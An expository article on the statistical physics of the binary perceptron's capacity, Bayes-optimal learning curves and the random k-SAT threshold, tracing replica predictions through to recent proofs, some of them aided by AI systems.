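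Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any output, so we can require $\sum_i w_i^2=N$, which puts the weight vectors on a sphere. If we also multiply each pattern's inputs by its required output, a weight vector $w$ classifies pattern $x$ correctly when $w\cdot x/\sqrt N>0$.

Gardner used replicas. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived the same result by the cavity method, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Take the solutions for the existing patterns, let $q$ be their typical overlap, and assume that any two weights are almost uncorrelated across them. For one new pattern, $w\cdot x/\sqrt N$ is then Gaussian across the solutions, with variance $1-q$ and a mean that varies from pattern to pattern with variance $q$. The fraction of solutions that survive the new pattern is

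$$H\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\,z\Big),$$

where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $x$, and $z$ is itself a standard Gaussian. Adding a weight instead of a pattern supplies the rest of the calculation. That step assumes that the patterns, too, are almost uncorrelated in how narrowly the solutions satisfy them. The RS result for the fraction $V$ is

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log V=\min_q\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\log H\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\,z\Big)+\frac12\log(1-q)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}\Big\}.$$

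As the number of patterns grows, the remaining solutions lie closer together and $q$ approaches 1. Since $\log H(x)$ is close to $-x^2/2$ for large positive $x$ and close to zero for large negative $x$, the first term then behaves like $-\alpha/[4(1-q)]$, while the last behaves like $1/[2(1-q)]$. Below $\alpha=2$ the minimum lies at some $q$ less than 1, but above it the expression falls without limit as $q$ approaches 1. The fraction is then zero, so the capacity is 2 patterns per weight.

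Thomas Cover had already found the exact answer in 1965 by counting how many of the $2^p$ possible labellings of $p$ points a perceptron with $N$ weights can produce. The fraction equals the probability of getting fewer than $N$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half at $p=2N$. It falls sharply around that point. In the large-$N$ approximation given in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, a perceptron with 100 weights has a 93 per cent chance of storing a random set of 180 patterns but only a 9 per cent chance of storing a set of 220. Cover's count uses neither overlaps nor replicas, so its agreement with Gardner's result was real evidence for her method.

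Mathematicians later proved Gardner's formula for continuous weights, including the version that requires every pattern to satisfy $w\cdot x/\sqrt N\ge\kappa$ for some margin $\kappa\ge0$. According to *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024), those proofs rely on convexity. If two weight vectors both classify a pattern correctly, so does their average, and the solutions therefore form one connected region that shrinks as patterns are added.

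### Four candidate capacities for binary weights

If each weight must be +1 or −1, averaging two solutions no longer gives a solution. Gardner and Bernard Derrida carried out the RS calculation for this case too. The logarithm of the number of solutions, per weight, is

$$s(\alpha)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\log H\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\,z\Big)-\frac{\psi(1-q)}2+\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(2\cosh\sqrt\psi\,z\big),$$

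with $q$ and $\psi$ chosen so that the derivatives with respect to both are zero. The pattern term is the same as before. The variable $\psi$ is the variance of the effective field on a weight.

Suppose that the capacity is again the point where $q$ reaches 1. There $\psi$ is large, $\log(2\cosh x)$ is nearly $|x|$, and the last two terms become $-\psi(1-q)/2+\sqrt{2\psi/\pi}$. The derivative with respect to $\psi$ vanishes at $\sqrt\psi=\sqrt{2/\pi}/(1-q)$, where the two terms add up to $1/\pi(1-q)$. This balances the pattern term, $-\alpha/4(1-q)$, at

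$$\alpha=\frac4\pi\approx1.27.$$

A simple count shows that this is impossible. There are $2^N$ weight vectors, and each classifies a random pattern correctly with probability one half. The expected number of solutions is therefore $2^{N(1-\alpha)}$, and the probability that any solution exists is at most this number. With 100 weights and 127 patterns, the bound is $2^{-27}$, less than one in a hundred million. The capacity is therefore at most 1. This matches the limit on information, since $N$ binary weights hold $N$ bits and cannot record more than $N$ random labels.

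Gardner and Derrida knew that replica symmetry had to break before $4/\pi$. The question was what to use in its place, and Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, found the evidence "somewhat confusing". They listed four special values of $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | The RS entropy $s(\alpha)$ reaches zero |
| 1 | The expected number of solutions falls below 1 |
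| 1.015 | The RS solution becomes unstable to small changes |
| 1.27 | The RS overlap $q$ reaches 1 |

The de Almeida-Thouless stability test does not detect that the RS solution is wrong between 0.83 and 1.015. The solution passes the test in that range, but its entropy is negative, which is impossible for binary weights, as it was for the spins of the SK model.

Krauth and Mézard chose 0.83 partly because of a geometrical argument. The binary weight vectors are the corners of a cube, and they lie on Gardner's sphere. If continuous solutions occupy a fraction $f$ of the sphere, we expect about $2^Nf$ of the corners to be solutions. By Gardner's formula, $f$ falls to $2^{-N}$ when $\alpha$ is about 0.85, where the typical overlap $q$ between two continuous solutions is only 0.5. So binary solutions run out while they are still far apart, and $q$ reaching 1 was the wrong criterion for capacity.

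They then looked for a solution with one step of replica symmetry breaking (1RSB), allowing some errors by working at positive temperature. The only one they found has $q_1=1$, which means that copies in the same group share a single weight vector. If $\Phi_{\rm RS}(\beta)$ is the RS value of $\log Z$ per weight, the 1RSB value is

$$\min_m\frac{\Phi_{\rm RS}(m\beta)}{m},$$

and the minimum lies where the RS entropy at inverse temperature $m\beta$ is zero. The random energy model freezes in the same way, although its high-temperature phase agrees with the annealed average and the perceptron's does not. At zero temperature this makes the capacity the point where $s(\alpha)=0$. Below that point the RS count of solutions stands.

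In 1989 the numerical support was mixed. One earlier estimate put the capacity between 0.6 and 0.9, and simulations of small systems gave 0.75 ± 0.05, which Krauth and Mézard called marginally compatible with their prediction. A better test used a negative margin, which lets the perceptron miss each pattern by a little. For 10 patterns per weight, they predicted a best achievable margin of −1.508, and simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02. They also tried a second step of symmetry breaking and found nothing new. That check relied on difficult numerical work, and they wrote only that their solution "might be exact".

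In *On the capacity of neural networks with binary weights*, Kocher and Monasson applied the zero-entropy criterion to the simplest network with two layers of adjustable weights. They obtained a capacity of 0.92 and compared it with results from exhaustive searches of small networks.

### From 0.83 to a theorem

The counting bound is hard to improve because the expected number of solutions is much larger than the typical number. At $\alpha=0.833$ and $N=100$ the expected number is about 100,000, although a typical set of patterns has almost no solutions left. Solutions to the same patterns lean in a common direction, their average, and most of the expected number comes from the few sets of patterns for which that average is unusual. Around 1999 Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and independently Michel Talagrand, lowered the upper bound only from 1 to 0.996.

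The geometrical argument was more successful. If the inputs are Gaussian, all directions are equivalent, so the region of continuous solutions has a random orientation and the expected number of cube corners inside it is exactly $2^Nf$. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, turned this into a complete proof that the capacity is below 0.847.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved a lower bound equal to the prediction. They used an iterative algorithm to locate the average of the solutions and then counted only the solutions with the expected relation to it. They could leave out the others because a lower bound requires only that some solution exists. The probability that this restricted count $Z$ is positive is at least $(\mathbb{E}Z)^2/\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$, and they showed that this ratio does not go to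 zero below the predicted capacity. Later work raised the probability to nearly 1.

Proving an upper bound requires counting all the solutions, so Huang reversed the order of the argument. He fixed their average first, then drew patterns for which that average satisfies the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations, the single-sample equations with a reaction term that Mézard had derived for the perceptron in 1989. These equations are linear in the patterns, so the patterns remain Gaussian and the expected count is easy to compute. At the predicted capacity, the count neither grows nor shrinks exponentially, and any fixed proportion of extra patterns drives it to zero. The hard part was showing that an event with exponentially small probability in this artificial model is also unlikely in the original model.

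Both theorems depended on an unproved statement about an explicit function. Ding and Sun needed a function of one variable to reach its maximum at zero, and Huang needed a function of two variables to be at most zero everywhere. Plots and ordinary numerical integration supported both statements, but rounding errors could in principle have hidden a violation.

Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, removed both conditions using interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries guaranteed error bounds through every step. Huang's function was harder to check. It is defined on an infinite plane, so Shmalo mapped the plane into a bounded region and checked that region piece by piece. The function equals zero at its maximum, and numerical evaluation cannot determine its sign nearby, so Shmalo proved that an upper bound on the function is concave along every ray from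 that point. The capacity at zero margin lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both ±1 and Gaussian inputs.

Two AI systems, Fable 5 and Codex, did most of this work. They found that some constants printed in Ding and Sun's preprint failed the check, and they replaced that step of the argument. They also made mistakes. An integration rule produced error bounds that were too narrow, and a second derivative had the wrong sign. Comparisons with separate calculations exposed both errors. Interval arithmetic could not have exposed them because the software library, Arb, "guarantees the arithmetic, not the formulas", as Shmalo writes.

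Krauth and Mézard's prediction has therefore been proved right at zero margin, 37 years after they made it, and $4/\pi$ is wrong. Huang's theorem extends to other margins, but only under numerical conditions that he and Shmalo checked at zero margin. Gong and Li (2026) also confirmed the predicted structure of the solutions. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, they proved that almost every solution differs from every other in at least a fixed fraction of its weights, so algorithms that move by small steps can find only exceptional solutions.

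### Learning from a teacher

A perceptron's ability to memorise random labels does not measure its ability to learn a rule. To study learning, suppose that the labels come from a teacher, a second perceptron with hidden weights $w^*$, and that a student has to predict the labels of new patterns. In the Bayes-optimal setting the student knows everything about this process except $w^*$, including the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from and how they determine the labels. The student's knowledge of $w^*$ is then given by the posterior distribution, which here is uniform over the weight vectors that agree with every label so far. These vectors form Gardner's set of solutions again, but the set is never empty because it contains $w^*$.

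The setting has a symmetry that the storage problem lacks. By Bayes' rule, the joint probability of the teacher and the data $D$ is $P(D)\,P(w^*\mid D)$. Given the data, the teacher is therefore distributed exactly like a draw from the posterior. If $w^1$ and $w^2$ are two such draws, then for any function $g$

$$\mathbb{E}\,g(w^*,w^1,D)=\mathbb{E}\,g(w^1,w^2,D).$$

This is the Nishimori identity, named after Hidetoshi Nishimori, who found it in spin glasses around 1980. When $g$ is the overlap, the identity implies that a student drawn from the posterior agrees with the teacher exactly as much, on average, as it does with another student drawn the same way.

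The identity also explains why replica symmetry is safe here. Take binary weights, and give the student a little extra information in the form of a noisy reading of each weight, $\sqrt\lambda\,w_i^*$ plus standard Gaussian noise. Let $q$ be the average overlap of two draws and $C_{ij}$ the posterior covariance of weights $i$ and $j$. Bayes' rule leads to

$$\frac{dq}{d\lambda}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[C_{ij}^2\big].$$

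But $q$ cannot rise by more than 1 in total. Integrating from 0 to $\lambda_0$ and dividing by $N\lambda_0$ therefore shows that the mean square of $C_{ij}$ over all pairs, averaged over that range of $\lambda$, is at most $1/(N\lambda_0)$. With $\lambda_0=1/\sqrt N$, both the extra information and the covariances become negligible as $N$ grows. Mézard's assumption that pairs of weights are almost uncorrelated is thus a theorem in the Bayes-optimal setting, at least for the slightly modified problem.

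Weak correlations make the overlap of two draws nearly constant for a given data set, so it cannot take the several values that replica symmetry breaking requires. A separate argument shows that this constant is nearly the same across data sets. The replica-symmetric equations may still have more than one solution, in which case the correct one is the one with the largest $\log Z$.

### Predicted learning curves

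With a teacher, the average of $\log H$ in the pattern term of the RS formula becomes an average of $2H\log H$, because a teacher's label is more likely than a random one to be the label that most consistent students would predict. The weight term also changes, because the field on each weight now points towards the teacher. Solving the equations gives $q$ for each $\alpha$. Two weight vectors at angle $\theta$ disagree on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of random patterns, so a student drawn from the posterior has an error rate of $\arccos(q)/\pi$. The best student uses the posterior average. By the Nishimori identity, this average has squared length $Nq$ and inner product $Nq$ with the teacher, so the cosine of the angle between them is $\sqrt q$.

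With continuous weights and many patterns, the error is about $0.62/\alpha$ for the random student and $0.44/\alpha$ for the best one, so it falls gradually and never reaches zero.

With binary weights, the error instead drops to zero abruptly, when $\alpha$ reaches about 1.25. Just below that threshold, the overlap $q$ has climbed to about 0.69, and the random student still gets about 26 per cent of new patterns wrong and the best one 19 per cent. Above it, the teacher is the only weight vector consistent with the data. Zecchina and Perrupato give the same threshold. It is above 1, as it must be, because the teacher's weights contain $N$ bits and each label supplies at most one, so a student needs at least $N$ patterns to identify them.

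Physicists had predicted such learning curves by 1990. Jean Barbier, Florent Krzakala, Nicolas Macris, Léo Miolane and Lenka Zdeborová proved the RS formula in a 2019 paper. Their theorem covers generalised linear models, in which the label depends on $w^*\cdot x$ through a known rule that may include noise. The perceptron is one of these models. They used an interpolation like Guerra's, but adjusted the path along the way so that the unwanted terms would cancel. This works because the overlap hardly fluctuates. They also derived the lowest achievable error on new patterns, which confirmed the old replica predictions for one layer in the Bayes-optimal setting.

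Results for networks with hidden layers are less complete. In 2018 Benjamin Aubin, Antoine Maillard and colleagues proved the RS formula for a hidden layer with a fixed number of units. A layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs is harder to treat when there are about as many examples as weights. Yizhou Xu and colleagues proved a formula for that case in 2025, but only for units that square their input. For more general units, Barbier, Francesco Camilli and colleagues derived an approximate theory in 2025 and extended it to several hidden layers later that year. Its predicted errors agreed well with Monte Carlo sampling from the posterior. Ordinary training algorithms often did worse because they converged to an inferior solution that also appears in the theory. The theory has not been proved, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from these simulations.

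### When the student's assumptions are wrong

The Nishimori identity requires the student's model of the data to be exactly right. Suppose a hidden value has variance 1 and the student observes it with added noise of variance 1. The best estimate is half the observation, with a mean squared error of 0.5, which equals the student's posterior variance. If the student instead believes the noise variance is 0.25, the estimate becomes 0.8 times the observation. The student then expects a mean squared error of 0.2, but the actual error is 0.68. Two draws from the student's posterior now have an average product of 1.28, while a draw and the true value have an average product of 0.8.

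In a mismatched perceptron, the overlap with the teacher can no longer be inferred from the overlap between students, so a theory has to track both. The covariance argument also fails, so replica symmetry may break. The storage problem is an extreme case of mismatch, because the labels are random and there is no rule to learn. Binary weights consistent with the labels still exist up to 0.833 patterns per weight, but they predict new labels no better than chance.

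Zecchina and Perrupato describe a milder mismatch. The teacher is a binary perceptron, but the student receives its inputs only through a fixed layer of random features and learns binary weights on those features. Even when the student has enough weights for training to succeed, isolated solutions that generalise poorly far outnumber the others. A weight vector chosen at random from all those consistent with the data therefore almost always generalises poorly, although much better ones fit the data equally well. In the matched setting, the same random choice gives an error at most $\sqrt2$ times the lowest possible.

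## The satisfiability threshold

The satisfiability threshold of random $k$-SAT, like the capacity of the binary perceptron, measures how many random constraints a system can satisfy. But each constraint in $k$-SAT involves only $k$ variables, and $k$ stays fixed as the problem grows. For $k=3$, physicists published two values that were too high before arriving at 4.267 in 2002. Mathematicians have since proved that the true value is no larger than this, but not that it is equal.

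A random formula has $N$ variables, each true or false, and $M$ clauses. Each clause contains $k$ different variables chosen at random and, for each one, a randomly chosen value that would satisfy the clause. An assignment violates the clause only if all $k$ variables take the other value. The clause density is $r=M/N$. In 1992 Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured that every $k$ has a fixed threshold $r_k$ such that, as $N$ grows, the probability that a formula is satisfiable tends to 1 at any density below $r_k$ and to 0 at any above it. They proved this for $k=2$, where the threshold is 1. According to the history in Gamarnik (2026), *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, nobody proved the full conjecture for $k\ge3$ until 2026.

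### Too many solutions on average

A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability $1-2^{-k}$, so the expected number of solutions is $2^N(1-2^{-k})^M$. For $k=3$ this tends to zero once

$$r>\frac{\log2}{\log(8/7)}\approx5.19,$$

so the threshold cannot be higher than 5.19. This is the annealed calculation again, and it has the usual weakness. With 1,000 variables and 4.5 clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions is about $10^{40}$, although large formulas at that density almost never have any.

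Early experiments showed that 5.19 was too high. In 1994 Scott Kirkpatrick, who co-developed the SK model, and Bart Selman solved many small random formulas by computer and extrapolated to a threshold of 4.17 ± 0.05. Two years later James Crawford and Larry Auton obtained about 4.26 from larger formulas.

Also in 1996, Rémi Monasson and Riccardo Zecchina published a replica-symmetric (RS) theory of the problem, which put the threshold at about 4.6, well outside the experimental range. They also concluded, correctly, that formulas just below the threshold still have exponentially many solutions. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2025) gives a trivial reason for this: a fixed fraction of the variables appear in no clause. In 3-SAT near the threshold that fraction is only about three in a million, but each such variable doubles the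 number of solutions. So the number of solutions drops from exponentially many to zero at the threshold, whereas the threshold for the binary perceptron is the point where the number shrinks to one.

In 2000 Giulio Biroli, Monasson and Martin Weigt allowed one step of replica symmetry breaking (1RSB), in an approximate form that made the equations manageable. Their threshold of 4.48 was better but still too high. They also found that the solutions split into separate groups above a density of about 3.96.

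### Belief propagation

In the graph that joins each clause to its variables, the neighbourhood of a typical variable looks like a tree, as in the matching problem. So if you delete a clause, its $k$ variables are usually far apart. The RS assumption is that they are then independent.

For a variable $x$ in clause $a$, let $\mu_{x\to a}$ be the fraction of solutions, with $a$ deleted, in which $x$ has the value that fails to satisfy $a$. Some of the other clauses containing $x$ need the same value of $x$ as $a$ does, and the rest need the opposite value. Then

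$$\mu_{x\to a}=\frac{P_{\rm same}}{P_{\rm same}+P_{\rm opp}},\qquad P=\prod_b\Big(1-\prod_{y\in b,\,y\ne x}\mu_{y\to b}\Big),$$

where each product $P$ runs over one of the two groups. If $x$ takes the value that fails $a$, it also fails every clause in the first group, and some other variable has to satisfy each of those. The factors are the probabilities that one does.

Suppose that $x$ appears in only one other clause, which has three variables and is satisfied by the same value of $x$ as $a$, and that the other two variables in that clause each have $\mu=\frac12$. Then $P_{\rm same}=\frac34$, $P_{\rm opp}=1$ and $\mu_{x\to a}=\frac37$. Listing the assignments confirms this, because a three-variable clause has seven satisfying assignments and $x$ has the failing value in three of them.

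Belief propagation is the algorithm that repeats this update across a formula until the numbers settle. For a typical large formula, the theory needs only their probability distribution, which one further update must leave unchanged. The logarithm of the number of solutions per variable is then

$$\mathbb{E}\log(P_++P_-)-(k-1)r\,\mathbb{E}\log\Big(1-\prod_{j=1}^k\mu_j\Big),$$

with $P_+$ and $P_-$ the weights of the two values of a newly added variable. The second term is a correction. A new variable arrives with $kr$ clauses on average, but keeping the density constant requires only $r$ more, so the calculation has to take $(k-1)r$ of them back.

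Chatterjee and colleagues proved this formula at low density, almost thirty years after Monasson and Zecchina derived it. Their proof requires the influence of distant variables on $x$ to die out with distance, as it does in matching, even when those variables take the permitted values that affect $x$ most. For 3-SAT they showed that this condition holds up to about 0.45 clauses per variable. Below 1/6 the problem is easy because the instance splits into small pieces, nearly all of them trees. The condition is known to fail above 1.64, so this kind of proof cannot work near 4.267. The RS count may well be right at much higher densities, because a typical solution does not give the distant variables their most influential values.

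### What clusters do to the calculation

Clusters are a more serious problem. Two solutions belong to the same cluster if you can get from one to the other through other solutions, changing only a few variables at a time. Moving to another cluster requires changing a fixed fraction of the variables at once.

Suppose the solutions form two equal clusters, and two distant variables, $x$ and $y$, are both true in one cluster and both false in the other. Each variable is true in half the solutions, so belief propagation assigns probability $\frac14$ to $x$ being true and $y$ false, but no solution has that combination. A new clause that depends on both variables will therefore rule out a different number of solutions than the calculation predicts.

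In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Zecchina dealt with this by counting clusters instead of solutions. Within a cluster each variable is either frozen, with the same value in every solution there, or free. If all the other variables in a clause are frozen at values that fail it, then $x$ has to satisfy it, and the clause is said to send $x$ a warning. The survey $u_{x\to a}$ is the fraction of clusters in which warnings from its other clauses freeze $x$ at the value that fails $a$. Survey propagation computes these numbers by an update much like the earlier one. In the form that Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) use in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, it is

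$$u_{x\to a}=\frac{U(1-\bar U)}{U+\bar U-U\bar U},\qquad U,\bar U=\prod_b\Big(1-\prod_{y\in b,\,y\ne x}u_{y\to b}\Big).$$

Here $U$ is the probability of no warning from the clauses that need the same value of $x$ as $a$ does, and $1-\bar U$ is the probability of at least one warning from the clauses that need the opposite value. The denominator is the probability that the warnings do not contradict one another. The calculation discards contradictory warnings because they correspond to no cluster.

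If every survey starts at $\frac12$ with $k=3$, each clause sends a warning with probability $\frac14$. If $x$ has one other clause in the first group and two in the second, then $U=\frac34$ and $\bar U=\frac9{16}$, so $x$ is frozen against $a$ with probability 0.37, frozen in favour of $a$ with probability 0.16, and free with probability 0.47.

If there are about $e^{N\Sigma}$ clusters, $\Sigma$ is called the complexity. Its formula is the earlier one for solutions, with clusters in their place:

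$$\Sigma(r)=\mathbb{E}\log(U+\bar U-U\bar U)-(k-1)r\,\mathbb{E}\log\Big(1-\prod_{j=1}^ku_j\Big).$$

The complexity falls as the ratio of clauses to variables rises, and for 3-SAT it reaches zero at about 4.267. Above that ratio there are no clusters, and so no solutions. This value is the 1RSB prediction of the threshold without the approximation that had led to 4.48. It is within 0.01 of Crawford and Auton's estimate.

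The physicists also tested whether one level of grouping was enough. In 2003 Andrea Montanari, Parisi and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi found that the solution is unstable to further levels of grouping when the density is below about 4.15, but stable at the threshold. Stephan Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina later extended the calculation to larger $k$ and found the solution stable at the threshold there too. These results were encouraging, but the tests covered only small changes to the solution, as the de Almeida–Thouless (AT) test does for the SK model.

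### A case that can be checked exactly

In random $k$-XORSAT, each constraint fixes whether the number of true variables among its $k$ is odd or even. These constraints are linear equations modulo 2, so one can find the threshold without the cavity method and compare it with the cavity prediction.

If a variable appears in only one equation, you can always choose its value last to make that equation hold. So delete the equation, and repeat until every remaining variable appears in at least two. What is left is the core, and the whole system has a solution exactly when the core does. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a variable reached through one equation has at least one other equation to keep it in place. An equation can do this only if its other $k-1$ variables are themselves in place, and the number that qualify is Poisson, so

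$$\rho=1-e^{-kr\rho^{k-1}}.$$

Per original variable, the core has $r\rho^k$ equations and $\rho-kr\rho^{k-1}+kr\rho^k$ variables. For $k=3$ it appears suddenly at a density of 0.818. Every solution of the core extends to the same number of solutions of the whole system. Typical core solutions differ from one another in a fixed fraction of their variables, so each one defines a separate cluster. The number of clusters is therefore 2 to the power of the surplus of variables over equations in the core, which makes the complexity

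$$\Sigma=\big[\rho-kr\rho^{k-1}+(k-1)r\rho^k\big]\log2.$$

The cavity method can also compute this quantity. If $n\ge1$ equations fix the value of a new variable, they agree with probability $2^{1-n}$, which contributes $(1-n)\log2$. Averaging over the Poisson distribution of $n$ gives $(\rho-kr\rho^{k-1})\log2$. An equation whose $k$ variables are all frozen holds with probability one half, so the correction term contributes $(k-1)r\rho^k\log2$. The sum equals the exact result.

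For three variables per equation, the complexity reaches zero at $r\approx0.918$. According to *The satisfiability threshold of random linear equations over finite commutative rings* (Gao and Morrison, 2026), Olivier Dubois and Jacques Mandler proved this threshold in 2002, and two other groups independently extended the proof to more variables per equation. The same formula holds for random linear equations over any finite field.

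The expected number of solutions of the whole system is $2^{N-M}$, which suggests a threshold of 1. This is too high, because the core can have more equations than variables even when the whole system has fewer. With 1,000 variables and 950 equations, for example, the core has about 672 variables and 695 equations, and the chance that it has a solution is at most about one in eight million. At the true threshold each cluster still contains about $2^{0.082N}$ solutions, so here too the solutions disappear while there are still many of them.

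### Clusters of different sizes

All the clusters in XORSAT are the same size, so the exact check could not reveal the theory's mistake in $k$-SAT, which was in how it handled clusters of different sizes.

Survey propagation counts every cluster once, regardless of size, which is right for finding out whether any solution exists but gives little information about where a typical solution lies. Suppose a formula has $10^{10}$ clusters with $10^5$ solutions each, and $10^6$ clusters with $10^{12}$ solutions each. Then 99.99 per cent of the clusters are small, but 99.9 per cent of the solutions are in the large ones. The 2002 theory had put the start of clustering in 3-SAT at about 3.92, where survey propagation first finds frozen variables. In 2007 Florent Krzakala, Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi, Guilhem Semerjian and Lenka Zdeborová recomputed it with each cluster weighted by its size, and three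 of them published more detailed calculations in 2008.

| $k$ | Clustering, each cluster counted once | Clustering, weighted by size | Condensation | Predicted threshold | First-moment bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.92 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 8.30 | 9.38 | 9.55 | 9.93 | 10.74 |
| 5 | 16.12 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.12 | 21.83 |

The revision was slight for 3-SAT, but for 4-SAT and 5-SAT it was large and in the opposite direction. In 4-SAT, some clusters with frozen variables exist from 8.30 clauses per variable, but they contain a negligible share of the solutions until the ratio is much higher. The satisfiability threshold did not change, because it depends only on whether any cluster remains.

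The new calculation also separated clustering from condensation. Just after clustering, the solutions are spread over exponentially many clusters. Two solutions drawn at random almost never share one, so their overlap still has a single typical value and the RS count remains correct. Past the condensation density a few clusters hold most of the solutions. Two random solutions then have a fair chance of being in the same cluster, and the RS count fails. In 3-SAT the two transitions coincide. (What clustering means for search algorithms is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

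For 3-SAT these densities remain predictions, but there are proofs for some related problems. In *Zero-freeness for random regular graphs up to the replica symmetry breaking threshold*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied the colouring of random graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours. They proved that, for any number of colours $q\geq3$, the RS count is right up to a certain number of neighbours and wrong beyond it. Away from that point, the count is right exactly when two randomly chosen vertices have nearly independent colours. For large $q$, the point is at about $(2q-1)\log q-2\log2$ neighbours, as the cavity method had predicted.

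### Proving that a threshold exists

Even the existence of a threshold was hard to prove. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut showed that the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens within a range of densities that narrows to zero as $N$ grows. But his theorem did not rule out that the range keeps moving, so that formulas with a million variables and formulas with a billion have different critical densities.

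A narrow enough range rules this out. A random formula on $2N$ variables is at least as likely to be satisfiable as two independent formulas of the same density, on $N$ variables each, are to be both satisfiable. So if the probability at size $N$ is one half, at size $2N$ it is at least one quarter, and lowering the density by about the width of the range raises the probability back to one half. Each doubling can therefore reduce the critical density by at most roughly that width. If the widths for all the doublings have a finite sum, the critical density must converge. Emmanuel Abbe and Montanari had shown that a width of $N/(\log N)^{1+\delta}$ clauses, for any positive $\delta$, would be enough.

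In August 2026, *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) proved a bound of order $N/\log N$ on the width of the window, the first improvement in more than 25 years. The bound fell just short of Abbe and Montanari's criterion because, after $j$ doublings of $N$, it is proportional to $1/j$ as a fraction of $N$, and the sum of $1/j$ is infinite. Carenini explained why repeating the argument could not supply the missing factor, then found a stronger bound, of order $N^{1/2+1/k}$ clauses. Zakharov (2026) notes in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* that this bound is more than enough to meet the criterion, which proved that a threshold exists for every $k\ge3$.

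Shortly afterwards, OpenAI published a second proof, which an internal AI model had produced along with solutions to several hundred other open problems. Gamarnik found the manuscript fairly short and technically readable, but repetitive, full of unusual jargon and unclear about its key ideas. So he wrote his own exposition, partly to understand the proof himself.

The proof adds random clauses one at a time and studies the number $H$ of clauses at which the formula stops being satisfiable. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution of the formula. If $f$ variables are frozen, a new clause rules out every solution with probability $(f/2N)^k$, because all $k$ of its variables must be frozen, each at the value that doesn't satisfy the clause. The proof must then show that $f$ is usually small.

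A variable $x$ can be frozen only if the clauses containing it, with $x$ crossed out, would rule out every solution of the rest of the formula. These shortened clauses have length $k-1$. Apart from a small error, adding one of them is no more likely to destroy all the solutions than adding about $2N^{1/k}$ ordinary clauses. So a formula with many frozen variables would probably become unsatisfiable after a few multiples of $N^{1/k}$ more clauses. The formula can be this close to unsatisfiable only during a small part of the process, and the average number of frozen variables over the whole process is only about $N^{1/k}$. The standard deviation of $H$ is therefore of order at most $N^{1/2+1/k}$, the same power as in Carenini's bound. For 3-SAT this is $N^{5/6}$, which is negligible compared with $N$. The comparison between one large formula and two small ones then completes the proof, without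 Friedgut's theorem or Abbe and Montanari's criterion.

Zakharov adapted this proof to a problem where a clause also fails if all its literals are true. There, flipping every variable in a solution gives another solution, so no variable is frozen. He replaced frozen variables with groups of variables whose values relative to one another are fixed. ChatGPT helped him check the proofs and suggested how to compare the threshold with that of a related colouring problem. For the colouring of ordinary random graphs, it is still not known in general whether a threshold exists.

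### Finding its value

Neither existence proof gives the threshold's location, but for large $k$ it was already known. In 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that the threshold equals the 1RSB prediction for every $k$ above some constant, which they did not compute. For the upper bound they used the interpolation method, with the output of survey propagation as input. For the lower bound they applied the same inequality as in the perceptron proof, but to the number of clusters, because the number of solutions varies too much from one formula to the next. The lower bound was harder to prove, but even the upper bound, as written, required $k$ to be at least 3,269.

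For smaller $k$ there is now an exact formula for the threshold, although it is difficult to evaluate. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) starts from the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. Divided by $N$, this number converges to a limit given by a formula that Mézard and Parisi had proposed for sparse systems. Their formula is the counterpart of Parisi's for the SK model and optimises over hierarchies with any number of levels. Mathematicians had recently finished proving it, but it was not obvious that it located the satisfiability threshold, because above the threshold the best assignment might violate so few clauses that the limit would still be zero.

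This does not happen. If the limit is zero at some density, then formulas at every lower density are satisfiable with probability tending to 1. The threshold is therefore the largest density at which the Mézard–Parisi value is zero. ChatGPT contributed substantially to this result. Panchenko asked it whether published results were enough to identify the threshold, and it pointed him to Carenini's proof and to a paper by OpenAI on 3-SAT. It also showed how to extend an estimate from the OpenAI paper to every $k$, and helped draft the article. While rewriting the arguments, Panchenko noticed that they also prove that the threshold exists, without relying on Carenini's theorem.

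Achlioptas and Vorobyev then proved that the threshold is at most the 1RSB value for every $k\ge3$, which is half of the physicists' prediction for small $k$. For a given density, the interpolation method turns any trial distribution of surveys into a lower bound on the number of violated clauses, and if the bound is proportional to $N$, the formula is unsatisfiable. They had to show that survey propagation supplies a suitable distribution even for $k=3$, which Ding, Sly and Sun had been unable to do. They proved that if every survey starts at $\frac12$, the updates converge at all densities between 4.20 and 4.28, and that the complexity passes through zero exactly once in that range. Computer calculations with guaranteed error bounds place this zero between 4.26678429349 and 4.26678429403. The upper figure is a proved upper bound on the 3-SAT threshold, but the lower figure bounds only the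 physicists' predicted value.

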